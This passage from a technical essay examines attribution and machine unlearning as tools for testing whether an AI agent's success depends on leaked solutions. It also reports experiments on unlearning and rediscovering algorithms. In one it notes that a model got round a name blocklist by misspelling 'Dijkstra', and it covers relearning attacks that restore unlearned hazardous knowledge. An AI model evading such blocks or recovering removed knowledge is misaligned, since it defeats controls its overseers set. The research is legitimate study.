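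Correcting for curvature clearly helps, but even the best method orders the results only moderately well. The repeated training required too much compute at 7 and 70 billion parameters, so Li and colleagues used a much weaker test for those models, checking whether one extra training step on the top-ranked documents made the query's answer more probable.

A high linear datamodeling score would not be enough for contamination research. The score is computed on random subsets of the corpus, which seldom leave out every copy of a solution (only 1 in 32 does if there are five copies and each subset is half the corpus). It also measures only how well a method ranks the results, but an experimenter measuring dependence needs to know whether the medal rate would fall by 1 point or by 40.

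### The question influence functions answer

The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that influence functions in their original form perform poorly in practice. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, investigated why. They trained small networks, deleted one random training example at a time and retrained from scratch. For five networks trained on handwritten digits, the rank correlation between the estimated and actual changes in test loss was between −0.08 and 0.12, so the estimates were essentially useless for predicting the effect of retraining.

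Bae and colleagues divided the disagreement into five parts. Two are ordinary numerical errors, from treating a curve as a straight line and from inverting the matrix only approximately. These were small. Most of the disagreement came from three ways in which the calculation differs from retraining:

- It starts from the finished model, while retraining starts from random parameters and may end somewhere else entirely.
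- Damping keeps the new parameters close to the old ones.
- Retraining a model that had not finished learning also changes how well it fits all the other examples, and the influence function leaves this out.

They then wrote down the problem that influence functions do solve approximately. Starting from the finished parameters θₛ, find the θ that minimizes

> (average change in predictions on the training data) − ε L(z, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θₛ‖²

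The first term penalizes changes to the model's other predictions, the second rewards doing worse on the deleted example, and the third penalizes changes to the parameters, with damping strength λ. Bae and colleagues call the solution the *proximal Bregman response function*. On the same five networks, influence estimates had rank correlations of 0.52 to 0.99 with the effects computed from this function.

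They conclude that influence functions accurately answer a different question from retraining, and that this answer is good enough for jobs such as finding mislabeled examples. That is fair, but the difference matters here because the removal standard is defined by retraining. A model trained without the winning notebook could learn the same trick from another source at any point in training. Influence functions instead estimate the effect of nudging the finished model away from the notebook while discouraging any other change. The two methods can easily give different results for whether the agent would still win its medal.

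Mlodozeniec and colleagues offer a partial defense. They treat each trained model as one draw from a distribution. Deleting one example shifts that distribution only slightly, so any change seen in a single retrained model is mostly chance. They call leave-one-out retraining "not broken, just noisy". When they compared distributions over many runs of small models, common attribution methods predicted the effect of deleting one example well.

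They also found examples whose deletion barely changed the average prediction but made predictions vary much more from run to run. Removing a notebook could similarly make an agent's results less predictable without changing its average medal rate. Dependence would not measure this effect because it compares only average success rates.

### Influence rankings checked against retraining

Until 2026, most studies of influence functions in pretraining assumed that highly ranked documents were responsible for an answer and then looked for patterns in them. Sindlinger and colleagues tested this assumption with the pairs of models described earlier, one trained with the sentences that supported chosen facts and one without. Accuracy with those sentences was 18.8% in one corpus and 20.5% in Wikipedia, and removing them had lowered it by only 3 to 4 points. The starting accuracy was low partly because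 a fact counted as learned only if the right answer came first under three different wordings.

For the ranking test, the team used only facts that the full model had learned and the filtered model had not, 52 in the first corpus and 261 in Wikipedia. For each fact, K-FAC, TrackStar and a simple comparison of gradients ranked 5 million sampled sentences together with the sentences removed for that fact. To isolate the answer, the team subtracted each sentence's influence on a wrong answer from its influence on the right one.

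At best, 35% of the top ten sentences in the first corpus and 26% in Wikipedia mentioned both names in the fact, such as Paris and France. For grammar, up to 86% of the top ten contained the right pattern for sentences like "There are few cars", but only 30% did for words like "himself". An ordinary keyword search found the right pattern every time for "himself", but did worse than the best influence method on most of the other grammar patterns.

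Many of the other highly ranked sentences were related to the fact. In Wikipedia, 66% of the sentences in K-FAC's top ten mentioned only one of the two names. Others were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute these to scaling all gradients to the same length, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text.

The figures of 35% and 26% may understate how well the methods work. The filter also removed some sentences that mentioned only one name, but the ranking test counted these as misses. Some of the chosen facts may also have been lost by chance. Even so, deleting only the top ten documents for each fact would probably leave many of its sources in the corpus.

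### More copies, worse rankings

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, tested attribution methods when many documents contain the same answer. Their benchmark, CATT, uses invented facts, so the model can't have learned them in pretraining. One task uses documents that teach new functions that always return the same value, and another uses documents that teach arbitrary rules for sorting objects, such as which queue a stalled vehicle joins. The team fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on between 1 and 50 documents per fact, all worded differently. For a fact with N documents, they counted how many of those documents an attribution method ranked in its top N.

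TRAK found about 90% of the documents when each function had one, but less than 10% when each had 50. EK-FAC fell from 70% to 45%, and the other gradient methods did poorly throughout. Adding irrelevant documents in the same format as the test questions reduced TRAK's success rate to almost zero. On the sorting rules, no gradient method found more than 32%. Keyword search did well on both tasks because each fact had distinctive words.

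Yu and colleagues traced the problem to individual tokens. Only a few tokens express the fact, but the standard score averages over every token in the document. The usual training loss, −log p, where p is the probability of the correct token, makes this worse. Once the model has learned a fact, it predicts the crucial token with near certainty, so the gradient for that token almost disappears.

Their first fix is to compute gradients from the *negative log-odds*, −log[p/(1 − p)], instead. The two gradients are related by

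> ∇(−log p) = (1 − p) × ∇(−log[p/(1 − p)])

The usual gradient is only 1% of the log-odds gradient for a token with p = 0.99, compared with 50% for a token with p = 0.5. Switching to log-odds avoids shrinking the gradient for well-learned tokens. The second fix is to average only the highest-scoring tokens in each document, for example the top ten.

In one test with 50 documents per function and irrelevant documents added, a plain dot product of gradients found 1% of the right documents. Averaging only the top ten tokens raised this to 30%, and switching to log-odds alone raised it to 35%. Making both changes raised it to 100%. Across six methods and all versions of the benchmark, the two changes together added 35 to 72 percentage points.

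These results measure whether a document states the fact, not whether removing it would change the answer. With 50 documents per fact, a method that accurately predicted the effect of single deletions should give each document a score near zero. TRAK's low ranking of a document may therefore be an accurate estimate of that document's own effect. But it is a serious failure when the goal is to find a whole group of target documents to remove.

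In a second experiment, which did involve retraining, Yu and colleagues used an existing set of factual questions, deleted the top-ranked documents and fine-tuned again. At the largest deletion size, accuracy fell by 8% with TRAK's original ranking and by 40% with the log-odds version. For EK-FAC, the two fixes together increased the drop from 30% to 46%. Log-odds accounted for most of the improvement, and selecting the top tokens made little difference.

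The fixes take little compute, and I expect them to help find copies of a Kaggle solution, perhaps alongside a keyword search. But Yu and colleagues tested only fine-tuning data and answers one token long. The best number of tokens to keep also varied between tasks, and an experimenter with a real corpus would have no list of correct documents to help choose it.

### 2,550 training runs for 50 deletions

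Li and colleagues compared LoRIF with true leave-one-out retraining, averaging over many runs as Mlodozeniec and colleagues advised. They took 1,024 short sequences of Wikipedia text and chose 50 at random to delete, one at a time. For each of 50 random seeds, they trained the smallest GPT-2 once on all 1,024 sequences and once without each chosen sequence, for a total of 50 × (1 + 50) = 2,550 training runs.

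Averaged over the 487 queries, the rank correlation between estimated and measured effects was 0.397 for LoRIF and 0.365 for LoGRA. Both are much higher than the near-zero correlations that Bae and colleagues found with single runs, which supports the view that noise was part of the problem. The correlations are still modest, and establishing them took thousands of runs, even with a tiny dataset and a model with 124 million parameters.

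Deleting larger groups gave clearer results. Li and colleagues removed the quarter of the full 232,585 text blocks that LoRIF ranked highest for a query, then retrained the model. Perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts the query's text, rose by 13.1. Removing the lowest-ranked quarter lowered it by 4.2, even though the model then trained on less data. The ranking evidently separates helpful from unhelpful text at this scale, but one competition's notebooks are a much smaller target than a quarter of a corpus.

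Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, had less success predicting the effect of groups of examples in ordinary fine-tuning. They used influence functions to find the training examples that most encouraged or discouraged declining unanswerable questions in four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. Deleting these examples, which made up 2.5% of the data, or doubling their weight had inconsistent effects, sometimes opposite to the prediction. Rewriting their responses changed the behavior strongly, and more than rewriting random examples did. The influence rankings therefore identified examples that could affect the model, but did not reliably predict the effect of removing them.

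### A medal has no gradient

All these methods need a gradient for the query. This is easy to compute for a sentence, because the sentence's loss changes smoothly with the parameters. It is harder for the result of an ML research agent, which may take thousands of steps, train several models of its own and receive either a medal or nothing. A tiny change in the parameters usually leaves that result the same, and occasionally reverses it.

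The agent's success rate does change smoothly, provided it chooses its tokens at random according to their probabilities. Reinforcement learning relies on the identity

> ∇(success rate) = average over attempts of [success × ∇ log p(transcript)]

where success is 1 or 0 and p(transcript) is the probability of everything the model wrote in that attempt. An experimenter could use this gradient in the influence function. However, the average is extremely noisy for long attempts, and each one on MLE-bench can take 24 hours. The result would also be a straight-line estimate, which is least reliable when removing the documents would cause a large drop, say from 60% to 20%.

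The probability of one winning transcript is a substitute that takes less compute. Luo and colleagues similarly used the probability of sample responses to approximate a model's tendency to decline. In the medical scan competition, though, the decisive part of the transcript may be one line that keeps each patient's scans together. Thousands of routine tokens would dilute that line's effect on the score, much as they did in CATT. Even if removing the notebook made that program less probable, the agent might still win with another one.

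Post-training adds a further difficulty because the derivation assumes a single loss and a fixed set of documents, while developers train an agent in several stages with different goals. In reinforcement learning, the model also produces its own training data. Without the notebook, it might never have tried keeping each patient's scans together, in which case training could not have rewarded it for that. An influence function calculated at the end holds those attempts fixed. According to Zhu and Cangelosi, SOURCE handles training in several stages more accurately, but an experimenter would still have to account for the attempts the model would have made without the notebook.

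Most outsiders can't do any of these calculations, because the calculations require the model's parameters and the training documents, and many developers publish neither. If only the parameters are public, an outsider can compute a score for a suspected notebook by estimating the curvature from other text. But the formula gives a score for any text, including a notebook written after training ended, so a high score would not show that the model was trained on that text.

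## Whether unlearning can stand in for retraining

Attribution methods need a gradient for the result they explain, which is hard to compute for a medal. *Unlearning* changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen chosen data. This avoids the gradient problem because an experimenter can run the changed model as an agent. For the medical scan competition, the experimenter would make the model unlearn all five accounts of the winning solution, let it attempt the competition a hundred times and count the medals.

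Unlearning is appealing mainly because it takes much less computation than retraining. Pretraining processes trillions of tokens, while unlearning is usually a short fine-tuning run on a few documents. In *Causal Routing for Unlearning* (Prenkaj, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2026), standard methods took 43 to 52 minutes to make a small model, Phi-3-mini, forget one public figure. Training the much larger DeepSeek-V3 reportedly took 54 days. An experimenter who wanted a separate result for each of the 75 competitions in MLE-bench could run unlearning 75 times, starting from the same finished model each time.

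### What the unlearned model should match

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs*, define success by comparison with retraining. The documents to remove are the *forget set*, F, and the rest of the training data is the *retain set*. Training involves chance, so each procedure produces a range of possible models. *Exact unlearning* produces each possible model with the same probability as retraining on the retain set. *Approximate unlearning* allows a small difference. One common version requires, for every set R of possible models, that

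> P(retrained model is in R) ≤ e^ε × P(unlearned model is in R) + δ

and that the same holds with the two models swapped. If ε and δ are both zero, this is exact unlearning. The difference can also be in behavior, which is all a contamination test needs. The unlearned agent should win medals as often as the retrained one would.

Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, point out that a model retrained without an example may still get it right by generalizing from other data. They call the goal of matching that retrained model *untraining*, and reserve "unlearning" for removing a whole concept or behavior given some examples of it. Most papers use "unlearning" for both. The document-removal standard calls for untraining, so if the winning notebook made no difference to the agent, the correct procedure leaves the model almost unchanged.

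### How the main methods work

The simplest method, *gradient ascent*, runs training in reverse. Ordinary training makes a document x more probable, and gradient ascent makes it less probable by minimizing

> average over F of log p(x)

where p(x) is the probability the model gives to the text. This quantity has no lower limit, so the procedure never settles, and a model that goes through too many steps stops writing coherent text.

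*Negative preference optimization*, or NPO, adds a limit. Let r be p(x) divided by its value before unlearning. NPO minimizes

> average over F of (2/β) log(1 + r^β)

where β is a positive constant. The loss approaches zero as r does, so it can't fall forever. Differentiating it shows that NPO pushes on each document as gradient ascent does, but multiplies the push by 2r^β/(1 + r^β). That factor is 1 at the start. With β = 0.1, it falls to 0.54 once the document is about 22,000 times less probable than before, and it keeps shrinking after that. A variant called SimNPO omits the comparison with the original model.

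Either method can include a *retain-set penalty*:

> forget loss + λ × average ordinary loss on retained documents

The second term penalizes changes that make the model worse at other text, and λ sets its weight. When the forget loss is gradient ascent, the method is called gradient difference. According to *Confess What You Know* (2026), the forget loss often dominates in practice, so the penalty only partly protects performance on other text.

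None of these objectives refers to the retrained model. They all lower the probability of the notebook's text, and the experimenter decides when to stop. If several forks of the notebook remain in the corpus, a model retrained without the notebook might assign its text nearly the same probability as the original model does, and then even a few unlearning steps would lower the probability too far.

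### Why the order of training matters

In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) define *retrain equivalence* as an unlearned model making the same predictions as a model retrained without the forget set. They argue that *local* methods, which use only gradients from the forget set, cannot guarantee this for models trained in stages. Gradient ascent, NPO and SimNPO are local unless they include a retain-set penalty.

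Suppose two models train on the same datasets in a different order and end up with slightly different parameters. A local unlearning method then applies the same rule to both, without using their training histories. If the rule moves the models apart, they can't both be close to the same retrained model.

Yu and colleagues prove that this happens with gradient ascent in linear regression when the model has more parameters than it needs to fit the data. A version with one parameter shows why. Let a model predict θ for an example whose true value is y, with loss (θ − y)². One step of gradient ascent gives

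> θ(next) = θ + 2η(θ − y)

where η is the step size. Subtracting this equation for one model from the same equation for the other cancels y and leaves a gap 1 + 2η times as large as before. With η = 0.05, the gap grows by 10% per step and is 117 times its original size after 50 steps. In the full theorem, the models' predictions on new examples also move apart exponentially, though possibly only after some initial number of steps.

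The objection that each model should have its own retrained version, trained in its own order, only delays the conclusion, because the gap between those two versions is fixed while the gap between the unlearned models keeps growing. A stronger objection is that language models aren't linear and experimenters stop unlearning after few steps.

Yu and colleagues fine-tuned five base models, with roughly 1 to 14 billion parameters, on general instructions, facts about invented authors, school math and refusals of unsafe requests. They placed the refusals first, second, third or last and kept the other three datasets in the same order. Removing the refusals leaves the same training sequence in every case, so after unlearning them, all four versions of a model should match the same retrained model. But after a single pass of unlearning, the change in GSM8K accuracy differed by more than 20 percentage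 points between orders for the two largest models.

The versions trained on the refusals last usually forgot them most slowly. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, gradient ascent lowered the average log probability of a refusal by 14.9 when the refusals came first in training and by 2.9 when they came last. Developers often add Kaggle tasks late in training, which may make them harder to unlearn for a contamination test.

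Yu and colleagues did not compare the unlearned models with a retrained one, so the experiment doesn't show how far any of them was from the target. The argument also doesn't cover methods that use retained data. They see these methods as a possible solution, but a resource-intensive one, since the amount of retained data needed usually grows with the variety of the training data.

### Information the model no longer holds

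*Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) describes an obstacle that arises even without training stages. For example, a learner might sort numbers into negative and positive and keep only the smallest positive example as its threshold. If the positive examples are 3, 4 and 8 in one dataset and 3, 7 and 8 in another, the learner returns 3 for both. Retraining without the 3 would return 4 for the first dataset and 7 for the second. An unlearning method that receives only the model and the deleted example gets the same inputs in both cases, so it can't get both right.

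The same problem arises with copied solutions, because a method given only the agent and the notebook can't reliably detect whether the corpus contains four other accounts of the solution.

The proofs concern simple learners, and a learner that stored its whole training set would not have the problem. Language models store much more than a threshold, so the size of the error for them is unknown. An experimenter with access to the corpus can also search it for the other four accounts, which again uses retained data.

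### Removing an influence or withholding an answer

In their position paper, Yoon and colleagues object that many evaluations count a model as having unlearned something if it merely stops giving the answer. A model can do this by refusing, answering vaguely or relying on an external filter. They give the example of a model trained without permission on another model's mathematical reasoning, which could refuse every question from that dataset and still be better at mathematics because of the training. Similarly, an agent that had learned to decline anything about the medical scan competition would win no medals, so its earlier success would appear to depend entirely on the notebook.

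The method of Prenkaj and colleagues shows how hard it can be to tell an unlearned model from a retrained one by its outputs. They leave every original parameter unchanged and add small networks that weaken selected signals when the input concerns the forgotten topic. On TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions about 200 invented authors, a statistical test found no significant difference between the modified model and one trained without the forgotten authors. Based on a separate test with adversarial questions about real people, they describe the knowledge as gone. But anyone who removed the added networks would recover the original model and all its knowledge.

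A relearning test checks for remaining knowledge by fine-tuning the unlearned model a little more. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026), models first unlearned ten TOFU authors. In the main test, they had to give an author's full name from details such as a birthplace and birth date. One harmless dataset for the extra fine-tuning contained other questions about the same authors. Another contained similarly worded questions about the full names of different authors.

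After 50 steps of gradient ascent, training on the first dataset never restored the forgotten names, even though its questions contained them. Training on the second restored them within a few updates, although it contained none of them. Yoon and colleagues attribute this to the second dataset's sentences being structured like the forgotten examples, so that training on either changes the parameters in much the same direction. Paraphrasing the forget set in varied forms before unlearning made the names harder to recover. These results suggest that fine-tuning an ML agent on unrelated notebooks with a similar layout could restore a solution it had apparently forgotten.

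### Two errors in a contamination test

If an experimenter uses the unlearned model in place of the retrained one, then

> estimated dependence = true dependence + (retrained success rate − unlearned success rate)

Suppose the original agent wins medals in 60% of attempts and one retrained without the documents would win in 20%, so the true dependence is 40 percentage points. If removal is incomplete and the unlearned agent still wins 45%, the estimate of 15 points is too low. If removal is complete but also damages the agent's general coding ability, it might win 5%, and the estimate of 55 points is too high. The two errors can also cancel, so the estimate may be right for one competition and badly wrong for the next. The same errors would distort experiments that ask a model to reinvent an algorithm it was made to forget.

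Relearning tests can catch incomplete removal, but they need a comparison model that never trained on the forget set, because any model may learn something from the extra fine-tuning. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) includes this control. After fine-tuning on a tenth of the forget set, the control model still needed long prompts to complete the forget-set answers. Some unlearned models recovered the answers much more easily, but one version of NPO stayed close to the control throughout. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) adds the precautions of measuring recovery on held-out questions and comparing methods at the same initial level of forgetting.

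To detect whether unlearning has damaged other skills, the experimenter has to test skills close to the forgotten material. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) did this with a Llama model in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*. They tested the forgotten material with WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge about biology and computer security, and the nearby skills with ordinary exam questions on virology, college biology and computer security. RMU, a method that distorts the model's internal representation of a topic, removed 48% of the model's accuracy on the hazardous questions and 28% on the nearby ones. Gradient ascent removed 55% and 57%, respectively.

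Some loss on nearby subjects might be legitimate, since a model retrained without the hazardous texts could also know less virology. But gradient ascent had severely damaged the model's general abilities too. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) notes that the usual check for WMDP uses all of MMLU, where few questions are close to the forgotten topics, so moderate damage to nearby subjects is easy to miss.

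The relearning test can be misleading without the damage test. After light retraining, the RMU model regained 27 points of accuracy on the hazardous questions, while the gradient ascent model regained about one point at most. Ataee and Triantafillou attribute the small gain to the model's collapse. If so, it isn't evidence that gradient ascent removed the knowledge more thoroughly. A rise in medals after light retraining could mean that the agent has recovered the solution, or only its coding ability. Testing sibling tasks before and after retraining helps distinguish the two, because a gain only on the original competition suggests that the agent recovered the solution.

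An experimenter could also make the model unlearn five unrelated notebooks of the same length. Any drop in medals would come mostly from the unlearning procedure. To check whether unlearning fully removes a notebook's influence, the experimenter could save a checkpoint, fine-tune the model on a notebook written after its original training, make it unlearn that notebook, and compare the result with the checkpoint. Yoon and colleagues recommend using such an earlier checkpoint as a reference when full retraining is impossible. However, recently learned material is usually the slowest to unlearn, so the error measured this way may not apply to a notebook from early pretraining.

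Some methods come close to the retrained model on small tests. *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (2026) measured how far the models' relative preferences for right and wrong TOFU answers differed from those of a retrained model. The distance was 0.268 for SimNPO, 0.050 for ULD and 0.016 for the paper's own method, EASE, although some of the uncertainty intervals overlap. In the TOFU tests of *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026), "retraining" means repeating only the fine-tuning. TOFU's invented authors are introduced during fine-tuning, so success at unlearning them is weak evidence about unlearning documents from pretraining.

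### Unlearning the leaked test questions

*Uncertainty-based Debiasing and Unlearning for Decontamination* applies unlearning to benchmark contamination. It assumes that the tester has the answer key but neither a clean model nor a list of the leaked questions. The tester uses five contaminated models trained on the same data in different orders. The models should give an answer similar probabilities if many documents support it, but their probabilities should vary more if they memorized it from one leaked question, because memorization depends on when the question appeared in training.

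Let σ be the standard deviation of the five probabilities for the correct answer. The method multiplies the tested model's probability for that answer by 1 − 2σ and divides the remaining probability among the other options. For example, a probability of 0.9 with σ = 0.2 becomes 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. The tester can use the corrected probabilities directly, which the paper calls *debiasing*, or fine-tune the model to reproduce them, which is the unlearning version.

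The experiments used two 3-billion-parameter models and two multiple-choice benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and MATH-MCQA. The contaminated models trained on half of each benchmark and the reference models on the other half, so both had training in the format. The first column of figures below gives the real effect of the leak, measured against the reference models. The other two columns give the drop in accuracy after unlearning, which an experimenter without a reference model would take for dependence. All figures are in percentage points.

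| Model and benchmark | Real effect of the leak | Drop on leaked questions | Drop on questions never leaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MMLU-Pro | 17.2 | 8.5 | 8.9 |
| Qwen, MMLU-Pro | 24.6 | 11.9 | 8.0 |
| Llama, MATH-MCQA | 22.1 | 12.1 | 6.8 |
| Qwen, MATH-MCQA | 19.8 | 10.0 | 7.0 |

Both errors appear in every row. Unlearning removed only about half of the real effect, and it lowered accuracy on questions that had never leaked, where the correct drop is zero. For Llama on MMLU-Pro, the two drops are almost equal, so comparing them doesn't show which questions had leaked. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that the method preserves performance on uncontaminated data.

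Debiasing brought Llama's accuracy on the leaked MMLU-Pro questions to 43.7%, close to the reference model's 43.4%, but it also cut accuracy on the other half from 42.2% to 30.0%. Question by question, the corrected probabilities were closer to the reference model's than the contaminated model's were, so the method recovers some of the right information.

Debiasing works only for questions with a fixed list of options. A Kaggle competition has no such list, because very different programs can win the same medal. Both versions also need five trained copies of the model, which few developers would release.

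## Asking models to rediscover algorithms they were made to forget

Under the removal standard, it doesn't matter that a model trained on a published method if the model could have invented the method anyway. An experimenter could check this by making a model forget a method and then asking it to work the method out again. Yang (2025), in *Unlearning as Ablation*, proposed this as a general test of whether language models can discover new results or only recombine what they have read. (An *ablation* removes one part of a system to find out what that part contributed.)

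Yang's procedure has three steps:

1. Choose a theorem or algorithm and list its *forget-closure*. This contains every statement, proof and program that gives the result, all paraphrases of them, the lemmas and building blocks that lead to it, and any indirect chain of reasoning that would reconstruct it.
2. Make the model unlearn the whole closure and check that nothing remains. The checks include indirect questions, a search for traces of the result in the model's internal activity, and a relearning test.
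3. Give the model only permitted axioms and tools, and ask for the result. A proof checker such as Lean or a hidden set of test cases decides whether the answer is right.

Yang reports no experiments but suggests a pilot with a theorem of moderate difficulty and the Knuth–Morris–Pratt algorithm (KMP), which finds a word in a text without rereading characters it has already compared. Yang would take success as evidence that the model can generate knowledge, and failure as a sign that it depends on stored fragments.

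### What failure would prove

KMP is fast because it first builds a table, called the prefix function, that records where the word repeats its own beginning. Yang gives reasoning about prefix functions as an example of deriving KMP from first principles. But the prefix function is KMP's main building block, so it belongs to the closure that the model is supposed to have forgotten. If the model retains it, much of the discovery is already done; otherwise, the model has to invent the prefix function too.

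Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, give a definition that makes the difficulty precise. Let K be the facts a model knows and R a set of rules for deducing facts from one another. The *deductive closure* Ω(K, R) is everything that follows from K under those rules. If unlearning removes the facts U, then a fact k is *deeply unlearned* when

> k is not in Ω(K − U, R)

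A model that meets this condition can't deduce k with the rules in R, however well it reasons. If it does derive k, either some of the closure remained or the model used a rule outside R. Axioms entail their theorems, so removing everything that entails a theorem would remove the axioms too.

Yang avoids this by keeping the permitted axioms, which leave at least one way to prove the theorem. The experimenter decides how long that proof is. If unlearning did no other damage, failure shows only that the model couldn't complete that proof. The mathematician who first proved the theorem probably relied on published lemmas, so a model without them may face a harder task.

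The definition also doesn't determine what to remove. In an example from Wu and colleagues, a model can deduce that Wyatt is Camila's child from two facts: Xavier is Wyatt's father, and Xavier is Camila's husband. If the model forgets either fact, it can no longer make the deduction. For more than half of the family relationships in their invented dataset, they found between 6 and 17 different minimal sets of facts to remove. Two experimenters could therefore follow the same definition and leave the model with different knowledge.

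Even with a single target fact, none of the four unlearning methods tested removed at least 80% of a minimal set, on average, while keeping at least 80% of the other facts. The models tested had at most 8 billion parameters.

Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, tested larger models and real knowledge, using 100 facts about characters in the Harry Potter novels. They compared unlearning only the target facts, unlearning every supporting fact they could find, and unlearning a *minimum cut*, the set of supporting facts with the lowest total penalty whose removal breaks every indirect route they had found to the targets. A fact has a higher penalty if the model is more confident of it. The table gives their results for Gemma4-31B-Base with negative preference optimization. A forgetting score of 1 means the model has completely lost the indirect routes to the targets.

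| Facts unlearned | Forgetting score | Answers about nearby facts unchanged | Reasoning test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100% | 81% |
| Targets only | 0.57 | 90% | 75% |
| Targets and all supporting facts | 1.00 | 0% | 0% |
| Targets and a minimum cut | 0.70 | 90% | 71% |

Removing all the supporting facts comes closest to Yang's proposal, but here it left a model that could not reason at all and so would fail to rediscover anything. Such a collapse isn't inevitable, since the same treatment lowered Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning score only from 90% to 88%. But a failed rediscovery means little unless the model is also tested to see whether it can still reason.

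Incomplete removal is the opposite risk. Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, found that current methods often suppress a scientific claim only superficially. The order of training also affects how completely material is removed. Yu and colleagues unlearned the same material from six versions of a small Llama model, each trained in a different order. Two versions lost both the original wording and its paraphrases, while the other four lost only the original wording.

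### Training a model to forget an algorithm

Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) ran a version of the experiment in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* The first version of the paper, from April 2026, covered 10 algorithms. The revised version covers 20 and uses three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. The researchers would have preferred to pretrain models without the algorithms, but that was too expensive.

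The models unlearned less than Yang proposed. Each lost one algorithm but kept related ones, so a model that had unlearned Dijkstra's algorithm for shortest paths could still name and use the slower Bellman–Ford algorithm, which updates distances in the same way.

Unlearning began with about 3,000 examples in which the model denied knowing the algorithm. To get these denials in the model's own style, Zhao and colleagues replaced the algorithm's name in a question with a random string, recorded the model's answer and then put the real name back.

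In the reinforcement learning stage that followed, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 40 to 60 questions about the algorithm. Some questions named the algorithm and asked about its content, while others described a problem that it solves. A second language model gave an answer a reward of 1 if it was readable and revealed no knowledge of the algorithm, and 0 otherwise. To prevent the model from learning only to open with a refusal, the experimenters started its answers with the words "Okay, I remember it". They also continued its ordinary training on about 20,000 mathematics and programming examples to protect its other skills.

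For the rediscovery test, Zhao and colleagues wrote eight versions of a programming problem for each algorithm and ran 128 trials at each hint level. In each trial, the model had up to 20 rounds to run Python code and submit a program. The program had to pass every test within a time limit based on the target algorithm's speed. After a failed submission, the same model was told to diagnose the error without giving the solution. Zhao and colleagues also read every program that passed. They rejected one that was supposed to find a majority element in a list but checked only 64 pseudorandom positions, so it could miss the element in the worst case.

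The three *hint levels* were no hint, a short statement of the general idea, and step-by-step instructions in words. The table gives recovery rates averaged over the 20 algorithms.

| Model | Original, no hint | Unlearned, no hint | Original, step-by-step | Unlearned, step-by-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 80.7% | 30.1% | 79.3% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 38.0% | 6.6% | 44.8% | 46.6% |
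| Gemma-4-12B | 80.3% | 35.2% | 84.3% | 73.2% |

Before unlearning, Gemma-4-12B solved all 20 problems at least once without hints. After unlearning, there were nine algorithms that no model recovered in any trial without hints.

The step-by-step hints describe the whole algorithm, so the high rates with them serve as a control, not as evidence of invention. With these hints, the unlearned models did nearly as well as the originals, so most of the loss without hints can't come from a general inability to write or debug the programs.

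### Dijkstra's algorithm and Strassen's

Dijkstra's algorithm finds the shortest routes from one point in a network to all the others. It repeatedly takes the nearest point it has not yet processed and checks whether going through that point shortens the route to any of its neighbors. In the April experiments, Qwen3-4B-Thinking recovered the algorithm in 23% of trials without hints, 84% when given the general idea and 98% when given step-by-step instructions.

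In one successful trial, the model began with a program that treated every connection as equally long, then tried Bellman–Ford, which was too slow. In the fourth round, it submitted a program that scanned all the unprocessed points for the nearest one, and that program passed. In a failed trial, it was still submitting Bellman–Ford in round 20, after writing that the time limit in the problem might be a mistake. The successful program reused a step from Bellman–Ford and added the right order of processing. This was real problem-solving, though the model would have had less to build on if the experimenters had removed the full forget-closure.

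Strassen's algorithm multiplies two large matrices by dividing each into quarters. The obvious method needs eight multiplications of these blocks, but Strassen found a way to combine the blocks so that seven are enough. None of the models in the April experiments recovered the algorithm at any hint level. A slow shortest-path program can be improved in stages, but a program with eight multiplications offers few clues to the combinations that need only seven.

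The two sets of hints also reveal different amounts. The general hint for Dijkstra's algorithm is to choose the nearest unvisited point and update its neighbors, which is nearly the whole algorithm. The general hint for Strassen's is only to divide the matrices and use fewer than eight multiplications, which leaves the hard part to the model.

Strassen's algorithm is also a poor test of forgetting for two of the models. Without hints, both Qwen models scored 0% on it before unlearning, so unlearning can't explain their later failures. Gemma-4-12B had scored 61%, so its score could fall.

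In a separate April experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained the unlearned Qwen3-4B-Thinking further on the Strassen problem, giving correct programs a higher reward if they ran faster. The model then solved five of the eight versions. But it had the step-by-step hint, which lists all seven multiplications, so it had learned to implement Strassen's algorithm correctly from a description.

A low score without hints doesn't always mean that a model lacks the knowledge. Before any unlearning, Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved the Dijkstra problem in 2% of trials without hints and in 90% with the general hint. The problem asked for "a brand-new approach", which may have steered the model away from an algorithm it knew. Gemma-4-12B did better on Dijkstra's algorithm after unlearning it than before, when it had succeeded in 52% of trials.

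### Blocking the algorithm's name

Zhao and colleagues also tested how much models rely on an algorithm's name. They left the model's parameters unchanged and used *name suppression*, which sets a token's probability to zero during generation if the token begins the name of the target algorithm or of another algorithm the model had mentioned.

Models got around the first blocklists. When "Dijkstra" was blocked, Qwen3-4B-Thinking wrote "Dijsktra" and then "DJikstra", so the experimenters extended the list over several rounds. The table shows average recovery without hints and the drop on AIME25, a set of competition math problems.

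| Model | Names allowed | Names blocked | Drop in points | Relative drop | Drop on AIME25, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 80.7% | 57.9% | 22.8 | 28% | 8.9 |
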